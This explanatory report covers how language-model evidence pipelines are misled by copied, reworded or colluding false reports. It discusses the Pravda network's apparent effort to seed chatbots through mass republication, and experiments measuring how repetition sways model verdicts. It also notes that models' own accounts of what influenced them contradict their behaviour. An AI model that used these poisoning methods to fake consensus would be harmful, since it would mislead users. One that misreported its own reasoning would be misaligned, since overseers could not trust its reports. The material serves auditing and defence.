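# Resisting repeated false testimony in language-model evidence pipelines

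## Evidence pipelines and how a false claim comes to be repeated in them

An evidence pipeline is a system that collects several reports on a question and combines them into one answer or verdict. The most familiar kind is a chatbot that searches the web before replying. Other kinds include automated fact-checkers, research agents that keep notes between sessions, and programs that put one question to several language models and merge the replies. A report is any single item that asserts a claim, such as a news article, a retrieved passage, a model's answer or an entry in an agent's memory. Its source is the outlet, person or model that issues it.

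Designers collect many reports because agreement among them is usually evidence that a claim is true. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the reports could have disagreed. If ten newspapers carry the same agency story, a system that counts them as ten independent reports will be far too confident in what the agency wrote, and any error in the story will appear well supported.

### One question, followed through

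The claim that Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, is false. Truth Social was never available in Ukraine, according to the company, cybersecurity experts and Ukrainian officials. The example comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit of ten chatbots by a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The claim is a good test case because few people besides those spreading it had much reason to write about it.

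A pipeline handles such a question in four stages. In the collection stage, software turns the question into search queries, sends them to a web index or a private document store, and retrieves a long list of candidate passages. The selection stage cuts the list to the handful that fit in a prompt, usually by scoring how closely each passage matches the question. An article whose headline announces the ban scores very well. Few articles report that no ban took place, because outlets rarely cover non-events until they need to respond to a rumour. The combination stage turns the selected passages into a single judgement, and the answer stage writes it up, often with links.

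Pipelines combine evidence in several ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system places the fetched passages in a language model's prompt and the model writes its answer from them. Other pipelines use a judge, a language model that reads the reports and returns a verdict on one claim: true, false or, if the designer allows it, unsure. In a panel, several models answer the question separately, though models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. A vote, a formula or another model then merges the panel's answers, and whatever does the merging is called the aggregator.

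When NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the false claim that he had. One cited three supporting articles, all from the same website. An aggregator has to decide how much evidence, if any, the second and third articles add to the first.

### What a second report is worth

Suppose the prior odds of the claim are even (1 to 1) and each source has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that it asserts the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. When one source asserts the claim, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The resulting odds of 2.33 to 1 correspond to a posterior probability, the probability of the claim given the evidence, of 2.33/3.33 = 0.70.

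A second independent report multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, giving odds of 5.44 and a posterior of 0.845. A third brings the odds to 12.7 and the posterior to 0.927. "Independent" here means that, once the truth of the claim is fixed, learning whether one source got it right does not change the probability that another did.

Logarithms simplify the calculation by turning multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.847, so each independent report in favour adds 0.847 to the log-odds of the claim, and each one against subtracts the same amount. Even odds have a log-odds of zero. A more reliable source adds a larger number, and a source that is right half the time adds nothing.

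The same rule shows that a copy also adds no evidence. Suppose an outlet reprints whatever the first outlet publishes. Once the first outlet has published a claim, the second is certain to repeat it, whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm is zero.

| Reports in favour | Log-odds if independent | Posterior if independent | Posterior if all copy the first |
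|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.927 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 4.24 | 0.986 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 8.47 | 0.9998 | 0.70 |

A reprint is evidence for a story only if the outlet is more likely to reprint true stories than false ones. If an outlet reprints 60% of the true stories it sees and 40% of the false ones, its reprint contributes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, or 0.41 in log-odds, roughly half the value of a fresh report. The zero in the calculation therefore assumes copying without checking, and a reprint by an editor who does some checking counts as some evidence, though less than a fresh report.

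Counting copies as independent reports can also reverse a verdict. Suppose two reporters separately find that a claim is false, while one outlet asserts it and two others copy that outlet. If we count all five reports, three support the claim and two oppose it, giving a log-odds of +0.847 and a posterior of 0.70 that the claim is true. The posterior drops to 0.30 if we count the copied report only once, because that leaves one report for the claim and two against.

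### Similar text, derivation, separate gathering and truth

Applying the arithmetic requires knowing which reports share an origin, meaning the observation or document from which a report derives. People often judge this by the reports' wording or by how many outlets published them, but neither determines whether reports share an origin. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, distinguish four properties: whether two texts are similar, whether one report derives from the other, whether the sources gathered their information separately, and whether the claim is true. Their software measures similarity and estimates derivation, but they state that their work does not establish the other two.

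Similar wording, derivation, shared origin and truth are distinct properties of reports. Two unrelated articles can match closely because both pages consist mostly of the same paywall notice. A language model can reword an article so that almost no phrasing is shared, yet keep every fact and name. Two outlets may each summarise the same press release without seeing the other's story, so their reports share an origin even though neither derives from the other. Independently gathered reports can also be false. Two independent sources, each with a reliability of 0.7, will both be wrong about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), while a single unconfirmed report may be correct.

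Repetition can pass for confirmation in three ways. A copy repeats an earlier report word for word or with light edits. A rewrite repeats its content in new words. Metales and colleagues use "copy" for both and treat a rewrite as one kind of copy. In collusion, distinct sources agree to assert the same false claim and each writes its own account, so no text passes between them.

| | Similar text | One report derives from another | Information gathered separately | What it fakes |
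|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Yes | Yes | No | Separate gathering, through a new outlet name |
| Rewrite | Little or none | Yes | No | Separate gathering, and the absence of derivation |
| Collusion | Little or none | No | No | Separate gathering alone |
| Independent reports | Usually little | No | Yes | Nothing |

Copying is the crudest of these methods, since anyone who compares the two texts can see it. Rewriting removes the matching wording. Collusion is even harder to detect because the texts differ and none derives from another, so checks on wording and derivation both correctly find nothing. The colluding sources misrepresent how they came by the claim, and that may leave no trace in the articles. Metales and colleagues list collusion as an open problem. When the shared claim is a lie, all of these methods make it look confirmed.

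### Repetition without malice

Most copying is not meant to deceive. News agencies write stories for other outlets to reprint, and newspaper groups share articles among their titles to save money. Journalists have long allowed for this by requiring two sources for a claim, each a person or document with its own access to the facts. Two papers running the same agency story do not meet that requirement.

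To measure how common reprinting is, Metales and colleagues drew a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from CC-News, a public archive of news pages, covering 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. Software that compares short word sequences matched 37,705 of the articles (18.9%) to a near-copy at another outlet. It grouped these articles into 12,243 chains of copies, of which 7,550 spanned two outlets, 3,858 spanned three to five, and 835 spanned six or more. At a reliability of 0.7, an aggregator that treated six such reprints as independent reports would reach a posterior of 0.994 based on a single story.

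The true rate of dependence is probably higher. The sample holds only about 28% of the archive, so it leaves out the matching articles for many stories, and text comparison misses almost all rewrites. Changing the similarity threshold moved the measured share only between 17.4% and 19.9%. The articles were also published before anyone could have a language model reword a story for almost no money, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much rewriting happens now.

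To find out what lay behind the matches, the same team labelled 150 of the detected pairs.

| Kind of dependence | Pairs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Agency story (AP, Reuters, Canadian Press, PA) | 52 |
| Titles of one owner sharing content | 40 |
| Licensed content other than agency copy | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Another outlet's article republished | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

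Of the pairs, 123 (82%) were real cases of dependence, and the errors all came from shared boilerplate such as login pages. Shared ownership and licensing together accounted for 62 pairs, compared with 52 for agency copy. Readers recognise agency copy, but shared ownership and licensing are harder to spot from outside because the articles may not credit an agency and the outlets' names may not show a common owner. The comparison group consisted of 150 pairs of articles published on the same day by different outlets, with a title word in common. Eight of these pairs covered the same event independently, and the rest were unrelated.

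The labels deserve some caution because an AI assistant drafted them from the articles' titles and openings, and it could see the detector's similarity score while doing so. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts or each other's work. They agreed on whether a pair was a real dependence in every case, and on the exact label in 84. The most common disagreement, in seven of the other 16 pairs, was between agency copy and shared ownership. The split between categories is therefore less reliable than the total.

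Language models can also cause a false claim to be repeated when a model summarises some reports, somebody publishes the summary, and a later search retrieves it as though it were a new account. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated this loop with twelve factual questions and four models from Chinese developers. In each round, two writers produced short articles from a packet of twelve items, of which six stated a false version of the fact and two stated the correct one. From the third round on, two further slots held either the articles from the preceding round or outside material of the same length. Liu compared the two conditions after the fifth round.

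Feeding the generated articles back raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share explicitly endorsing it by 8.33 points. The writers had evidently become more careful in tone, attributing the claim to others or describing a dispute, but they kept every detail needed to repeat it. An evaluator who checks only whether each article affirms the claim would see an improvement, even though a pipeline that collects the articles as reports would take in more articles containing it.

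The effect is small in absolute terms. Two writers, four models and twelve facts make 96 final-round articles in each condition, so the two differences amount to seven and eight articles. They also varied by fact and by model. Liu also tried removing the concrete false detail from the returned articles while keeping the surrounding discussion, and later writers reproduced the error about as often, which is unsurprising because half of each packet still asserted it. The simulation supports the modest conclusion that recirculation can keep a false claim in circulation after writers stop vouching for it. It cannot show how often this happens on the open web, because its packets were weighted three to one towards falsehood.

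### Deliberate repetition: the Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to fake agreement on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of websites unconnected with the Russian newspaper Pravda. It began publishing in April 2022, and Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024. Viginum traced its administration to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network ran about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, and the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles a year.

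Very few people read these sites. One English-language site averages 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites were meant for software. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they call the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning saturating the web with a narrative so that language models will reproduce it.

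The network has many sources but few origins, because it writes nothing of its own and republishes Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an Atlantic Council group that studies influence operations, counted the outlets that the network's articles mention. In its *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, the state agency TASS comes first with 136,000 articles, followed by RIA Novosti with 99,000 and Lenta with 89,000. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, so a pipeline that trusts Wikipedia may receive the same claim from a far more reputable source.

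Whether any of this works is disputed, and the two main studies differ in almost every design choice. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the 207 false claims it attributes to the network, using three styles of prompt for each claim. The styles were neutral questions about the claim ("innocent"), questions that presupposed it was true ("leading"), and attempts to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no verdict. In 56 responses, the chatbot linked directly to one of the network's false stories.

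Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied with their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 responses, only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the falsehood. Most of the others included some warning, although about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one named it as a source of disinformation.

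Their main argument is based on which questions produced the citations. Five questions came from the NewsGuard audit and produced 14 citations. Five more, modelled on obscure stories found only on Pravda sites, produced 20. The remaining three asked about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and produced none. The researchers reason that if the network had groomed the models, its sites should be cited across all kinds of question. They were cited only where reputable outlets had written little or nothing, a gap that search researchers call a "data void".

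The 33% and 5% figures measure different things. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, whereas the reply used no malign prompts and required yes-or-no answers. NewsGuard also scored a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues object that the audit mixed claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged, and that NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its coding scheme. The first objection looks only partly right, since NewsGuard's stated rules count a response as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation. The second is fair, because nobody can rescore the 33% without the full prompts and coding scheme.

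The studies agree much more closely on citations. Links to the network's stories appeared in 12% of NewsGuard's responses, against 8% in the reply, or 9% on the five questions borrowed from the audit. The reply's sample is also effectively smaller than 416 responses, because it consists of eight repetitions of each of 52 combinations of chatbot and question. For three of the four chatbots, the repetitions differed only 3 to 4% of the time. Eight nearly identical answers from one chatbot provide little more evidence than one, and counting them separately is the error this report addresses.

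Later work mostly supports the view that thin coverage matters, with large differences according to how the investigators chose their questions:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives, half neutral and half leading. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.
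- Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, a NewsGuard audit from May, report that Anthropic's Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 responses to ordinary prompts. One was a made-up figure for Ukrainians dying at the Hungarian border, which 11 Pravda sites had carried. The audit covers one chatbot and ten pro-Kremlin claims.
- In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested topics selected because mainstream coverage was missing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of 128 answers each.
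- Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* summarises a NATO-affiliated study of 31,739 answers to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Of 4,531 citations to sources that the study classed as hostile, 44 led to the Pravda network. Long-established Russian outlets and the foreign ministry supplied far more. The study counted citations, which need not mean that the answer repeated anything false.

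In these audits, the network rarely appears in answers to ordinary political questions but appears fairly often when someone asks about a claim that almost nobody else has covered. That fits the data-void account, but it does not settle whether the millions of repetitions have any effect, because none of the audits varied the number of copies while holding other coverage fixed. The two explanations are also less opposed than the exchange suggests. Lawfare describes repetition as a way of exploiting data voids, and NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich in which errors rose when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse. Alyukov and colleagues answer that the network republishes everything, niche or not, and so does not seem to target voids. But a network that republishes everything will fill whatever voids exist, whether or not it targets them.

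In the log-odds sum, the effect of repeated copies depends on how many independent reports deny the claim. If eight deny it, three copies of a false report make little difference, even if the aggregator counts them as three separate reports. If none deny it, one copy is enough to decide the verdict, and the others mainly take up places in the prompt and add links to the answer. An audit of a pipeline should therefore include questions that reputable sources have barely covered. A test set of famous, thoroughly debunked falsehoods would have shown no Pravda citations in the 2025 reply.

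### The same error in people

People make this mistake too. In what psychologists call the illusion of consensus, hearing a claim several times from one source can raise confidence much as hearing it from several sources would. Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating signals that share a component as though each were entirely new information. Both differ from the simpler effect in which a repeated statement feels more accurate because it is familiar. That effect doesn't depend on beliefs about sources, whereas the illusion of consensus is a mistake about how many sources there are.

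People sometimes give more weight to separate sources than to one source repeated. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* reports two experiments in which participants rated their confidence in a claim as supporting posts accumulated in a mock social media feed. Some saw support that traced back to one source (dependent consensus), and others saw support from separate sources (independent consensus). After a few posts, the two kinds had about the same effect on confidence. As the number of posts grew, independent consensus had the larger effect, whether the claim was positive or negative in tone. Participants' written explanations were consistent with this result.

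This is better than ignoring dependence, but it falls short of the correct calculation, which gives different probabilities by the second report (0.845 for separate sources and 0.70 for copies). Part of the pattern might also appear in someone who discounted copies correctly from the start. The correct gap grows from 0.145 at two reports to 0.227 at three and nearly 0.30 at ten, so an experiment of a given size detects it more easily as reports accumulate. The result shows that people give extra weight to separate sources when there are enough of them, but not whether they learn to do so as the posts accumulate or did so weakly from the start.

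## Measuring how far repeated reports move a model

Researchers can put a language model through much the same experiment as the people who rated claims in a mock social media feed. They show the model one report of a claim and record whether it accepts the claim, then repeat the test in a fresh prompt with three reports, or ten. Nothing carries over between prompts, so they can test every claim with each number of reports. If the extra reports are copies made without checking the claim, they add no evidence, and the model should accept claims as often as it does with one report.

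### The basic test

The tester holds the claim fixed and varies the number of reports, their wording and the names of the outlets one at a time to see which of them the model responds to. On the web these usually change together, because a story picks up new outlets and phrasings as it spreads.

Most of these experiments use invented people, places or organisations. If a model rejects ten copies of the claim that Zelensky banned Truth Social, it may have discounted the copies, or its training data may have included a debunking. The training data contains nothing about an invented person, so the reports are the only evidence. Metales and colleagues checked this by also presenting each claim without reports. Without reports, their four judges accepted at most 1% of the false claims about invented people.

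The test also needs true claims of the same form, because a judge that answers "false" to everything will reject every falsehood. Metales and colleagues used 320 claims: 80 false and 80 true ones about invented people, 80 false versions of well-known facts, and 80 genuine updates to well-known facts. The judges accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as they should, since they had nothing in the prompt to distinguish the two. If a defence lowers acceptance of false claims, its effect on true claims has to be checked too, because it may only have made the judge harder to convince of anything.

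*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) adds a check on comprehension. Its benchmark asks questions such as which cabinet holds a reference binder, and varies the source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence and whether the reports share an origin across eight conditions. Separate questions ask the model to count how many of a source's earlier reports proved correct. This separates models that misread the record from those that count correctly but ignore the count when choosing a cabinet.

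### Copies, outlets and wording

Metales and colleagues ran the basic test on two small models on local hardware, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prompted each judge to act as a careful fact-checker and answer True or False. Each report was one sentence under an invented outlet's name, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". The table gives the share of the 80 false claims about invented people that each judge accepted, with a margin of error of up to 0.11.

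| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 3 copies, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 5 copies, five outlets | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 10 copies, ten outlets | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 copies, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 3 wordings, three outlets | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
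| 3 copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 wordings from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 0.34 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 3 copies among 7 unrelated reports | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Every condition used the same 80 claims, so verdicts can be compared claim by claim. When the number of copies of a report rose from one to three, Llama 3.2 newly accepted 52 claims and phi4 newly accepted 55, and neither dropped any. Gemini Pro newly accepted 22 but dropped 12. Flipping a fair coin 34 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so the rise in its acceptance rate from 0.64 to 0.76 is not statistically significant. Gemini Flash had almost no room to rise because it already accepted 93% of the claims after a single report.

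The outlets' names strongly affected the local judges. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from three outlets, but none when one outlet issued all three. With one outlet, phi4 accepted 62%, compared with 21% for a single report, so repetition alone moved it, and extra outlets moved it further. The difference between one outlet and three was not significant for Gemini Pro. The invented outlets had no reputation, and a new name costs an attacker little more than a domain registration. The Pravda network's many domains provide ample variety of the kind that moved Llama 3.2 and phi4.

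Gemini Pro and phi4 accepted fewer claims when the identical copies came from Reuters, AP and BBC News than when the copies came from unknown outlets. The researchers suggest that the same sentence from three rival organisations may look suspicious. This explanation fits the rows with different wordings, where the famous names made no difference, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Wording produced the largest difference between the models. Gemini Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, 19 more than with identical copies. Llama 3.2 did the opposite, falling from 0.71 with identical copies to 0.34 with different wordings. The new wordings added no facts and gave no sign that anyone had gathered the information separately, so Gemini Pro's response to them was as mistaken as the local judges' response to copies. Gemini Pro's mistake would also be more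 dangerous in practice, because rewrites are easy to produce and harder to detect than copies.

Both local judges accepted fewer claims at ten copies than at three. For Llama 3.2, the longer prompt may be enough to explain the drop, because placing three copies among seven unrelated reports lowered its acceptance to 0.40. Prompt length does not explain phi4's drop, but part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted answers as rejections if they ran past the length limit before giving a verdict. Excluding those answers raises phi4's ten-copy figure from 0.50 to 0.61. The drop is not a reliable defence, because Gemini Pro did not show it and an attacker who knew about it could stop at three copies.

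### What a forced verdict hides

A judge that must answer True or False has to answer "true" even when it rates a claim only slightly more likely than not. That can be reasonable when the only evidence is one supporting report, even one from an unknown outlet. Gemini Flash's 0.93 therefore does not show that the model was confident, and a forced verdict cannot show whether more copies of the report would have made it more confident.

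Metales and colleagues repeated some of the conditions with a third answer, Unsure. Gemini Pro then accepted 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three different wordings. The first two figures had been 64% and 76% under the forced choice, which had hidden most of the model's sensitivity to copies. Phi4's results were much the same in both versions, with acceptance rising from 33% to 96%. Neither model answered False to any of these claims.

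An audit should let the model answer "unsure" or record the probability it gives to each answer. Recording probabilities gives a finer measurement, but some commercial providers withhold them.

None of the four judges is among the newest models, and the two local ones were compressed versions. Anyone auditing a pipeline can reuse the design but should measure the rates again on the model the pipeline uses.

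### Repetition against a better source

Real searches often return reports that disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, a paper from the ACL 2026 conference on language processing, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested how models respond when a weak source repeats a claim that a stronger source contradicts. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables about an invented entity that differed in one value, such as a date of birth. Each table named an invented source, and the model had to choose between the two values. They showed each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

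To measure a source's effect, the researchers added its label to an answer's table and recorded the change in that answer's probability. All 13 models favoured labelled tables over unlabelled ones. In the overall ranking across models, government agencies came first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users below both.

They then set one government table against social media support in three forms:

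| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table, with both users named in its heading | 6.2 |

In the first two forms, every model switched to the social media answer. In the third, the models kept their preference for the government. The first result need not be a mistake, because two independent witnesses can outweigh one slightly better witness. The second is clearly a mistake, because a user who posts the same table twice adds no new evidence. Compared with these, the third result suggests the opposite error, because a second user counted for little unless the table appeared again. The models responded mainly to repeated text and very little to the number of sources.

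*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) tests the same contrast by presenting identical content either as several records or as one. Every prompt has six slots, so that differences in length or layout do not confound the comparison.

Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters appears in both main studies, with conflicting results. In the fact-checking study, it accepted none of the claims when one outlet issued three copies. In the table experiment, it favoured the repeated answer, like every other model, even when one user had supplied both tables. The fact-checking study asked for a verdict on a single claim and used a compressed version of the model, while the table experiment asked for a choice between two values. Whichever difference is responsible, this model's sensitivity to outlet names varies with the setup, so a test should include the pipeline's own prompt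 format.

Schuster and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering, and they tested repetition only with a forced choice. But they offered a "can't be answered" option in the experiment on source types. Most models seldom chose it, and the ranking of sources persisted for 11 of the 13 models.

### One argument reworded, or several arguments

Tests with invented facts are clean, but they leave out argument. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used contested yes-or-no questions about the real world, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents from web searches. The documents, about nine per question, are split almost evenly between yes and no.

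For each question in a random subset of 200, Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that contradicted that answer. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other. Naphade measured how often the models changed their answers, and after how many documents.

| Model | Changed answer: distinct documents | Changed answer: paraphrases | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrases |
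|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases of one document changed more answers than distinct documents did, by 6 to 12 percentage points. With 200 questions, the smaller gaps would not be convincing for one model alone, but the difference was in the same direction for all four models. When a model did change its answer, however, it needed fewer distinct documents than paraphrases. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents also changed more answers when the prompt held only one or two documents.

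That early lead must come from the texts themselves or from the choice of document, because a prompt with one document contains no repetition in either condition. The same difference could affect the later points too. The experiment supports the claim that rewording one argument can persuade a model about as well as giving it several different arguments, but its evidence that rewording persuades better is weaker.

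When the prompt already held one document for each side, the models changed their answers less often and needed more documents to do so. Distinct documents then influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, although paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models. Naphade concludes that pipelines should deliberately retrieve dissenting documents. That is sensible for contested questions, but a data void has no dissenting documents to retrieve.

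Naphade also reports that larger models shift less in response to evidence, but the numbers are not very consistent. The fitted curve predicts an average shift of about 0.12 for a model with 70 billion parameters, while the figure given for Llama-3.1-70B is 0.0074, so estimating the shift from model size is not a safe substitute for running the test.

### Where repetition has little effect

Prior knowledge gives a model some protection against repeated false reports. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, three copies raised phi4's acceptance of false versions of well-known facts from 0.07 to 0.24, far less than the rise to 0.90 for invented people. Acceptance rose from 0.06 to 0.31 for Gemini Flash and from 0.06 to 0.16 for Gemini Pro. But prior knowledge also makes models resist true reports. With three copies supporting them, genuine updates to known facts reached an acceptance of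 only 0.20 for phi4, 0.39 for Gemini Flash and 0.11 for Gemini Pro. A judge that rejects a false report about a country's leader may also reject a true report that the leader has changed.

Some models show no effect of repetition even without a strong prior. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested models for the illusory truth effect, the human tendency to believe familiar statements. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts each, and one statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. In other runs, the model rated importance, interest and sentiment, to separate an effect on truth from a general liking for familiar things.

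| Model | Change in truth rating after repetition | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | Rose, but by less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | Rose, with importance up by more than truth |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | Fell |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | Interest and sentiment fell slightly; importance unchanged |

The researchers interpret Gemma's result as a genuine illusory truth effect and Qwen's as a response to familiarity in general. The study collected 336,000 ratings, but repeat runs gave nearly identical answers, so the 100 statements and the ten sets of feeds for each better reflect the amount of evidence. The surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself. An auditor should therefore vary the unrelated material in the prompt as well as the reports under test.

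This experiment measures familiarity, which is only part of the problem in an evidence pipeline. The repeated post was not backed by several outlets, and nobody asked the model to weigh evidence, so GPT-5-nano's null result does not show that the model would discount three news reports of the same claim.

For Gemma and Qwen, repetition raised truth ratings most for statements that were rated low when new. For Gemma, the fitted line implies that a statement rated 2 when new would gain about 1.6 points from repetition, while one rated 6 would gain about 0.1. Statements with higher initial ratings still tended to be rated higher after repetition, but the gap was smaller.

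Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe a similar pattern with a formula. They compare a model's preference between two answers before and after a message proposes one of them:

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + *t*

Here *t* is the push from the message, and *w* is the weight the model's earlier opinion keeps. Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1, because new evidence should add to what was already known without erasing any of it. Kawada and Kellis measured values of *w* between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems in all nine models they tested.

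Suppose a model initially gives odds of 20 to 1 against a wrong answer, a log-odds of −3.0, and a message pushes towards that answer with *t* = 2. With *w* = 1, the log-odds rise to −1.0, and the wrong answer has a probability of 0.27 against its rival. With *w* = 0.4, they rise to 0.8, and the probability is 0.69. The message adds 2 to the log-odds in both cases, but *w* = 0.4 first shrinks the initial log-odds from −3.0 to −1.2.

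The model's initial probabilities still matter, so a wrong answer it already rated fairly likely is more persuasive than one it rated implausible. Kawada and Kellis confirmed this in more than ten million trials with twelve models, on subjects including physics and genetics. In their example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15. The correct answer is 127, but a model that tends to make the same mistake will easily accept 137. The most dangerous false reports in a pipeline are therefore those that match the model's own likely errors.

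They also found that messages arriving one after another had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A model can show this pattern, which resembles a discount for repetition, without detecting that any message is a copy. If the formula applied afresh to each message with *w* = 0.4, the total effect could never exceed about 1.7 times that of the first message, whether the messages were copies or independent. An auditor can identify a real discount for repetition only by including independent reports and checking that they have more effect than copies.

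### The stated accuracy of a source

The formula for independent reports gives a source with reliability 0.9 about 2.6 times the weight, in log-odds, of one with reliability 0.7. A pipeline that includes its sources' track records can therefore gain as much from one good report as from several mediocre ones, if the model uses those records.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two recent models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The experiment took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of the most plausible wrong answer. Some prompts stated the percentage of earlier questions that the source had got right. As that percentage rose, the models adopted the wrong answer more often. Models should give more weight to a more accurate source,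 but this result does not show that they gave the percentage the right weight. The experiment varied the description of the source but not the number of reports, so it does not show how these newer models treat copies of the same report.

In a second comparison, the researchers added questions that the models had initially got wrong, each paired with a claim for the correct answer, so that half of the suggestions would now improve the result. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Prompts warning the models against deferring to the user reduced both switches to wrong answers and switches to correct ones, which suggests that a general instruction to be sceptical will make a pipeline miss some correct updates.

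### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model which reports influenced it would take less work, but several of these studies found such answers unreliable. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents.

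Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when choosing between conflicting tables. Kawada and Kellis found a wider gap on logic problems, where models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer in a separate check then adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases. A judge's statement that it has ignored the duplicates is therefore poor evidence that it has, so the tester has to remove them and see whether the verdict changes.

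### Matching the remedy to the pattern

| Pattern | Result in the test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling after one report | High acceptance of a single report, and little change after that | Allow an "unsure" verdict, and require a second origin for claims that matter |
| Sensitivity to count | Acceptance rises with identical copies | Merge copies before the model sees them |
| Sensitivity to wording | Reworded reports persuade more than identical ones | Detect and merge rewrites as well as copies |
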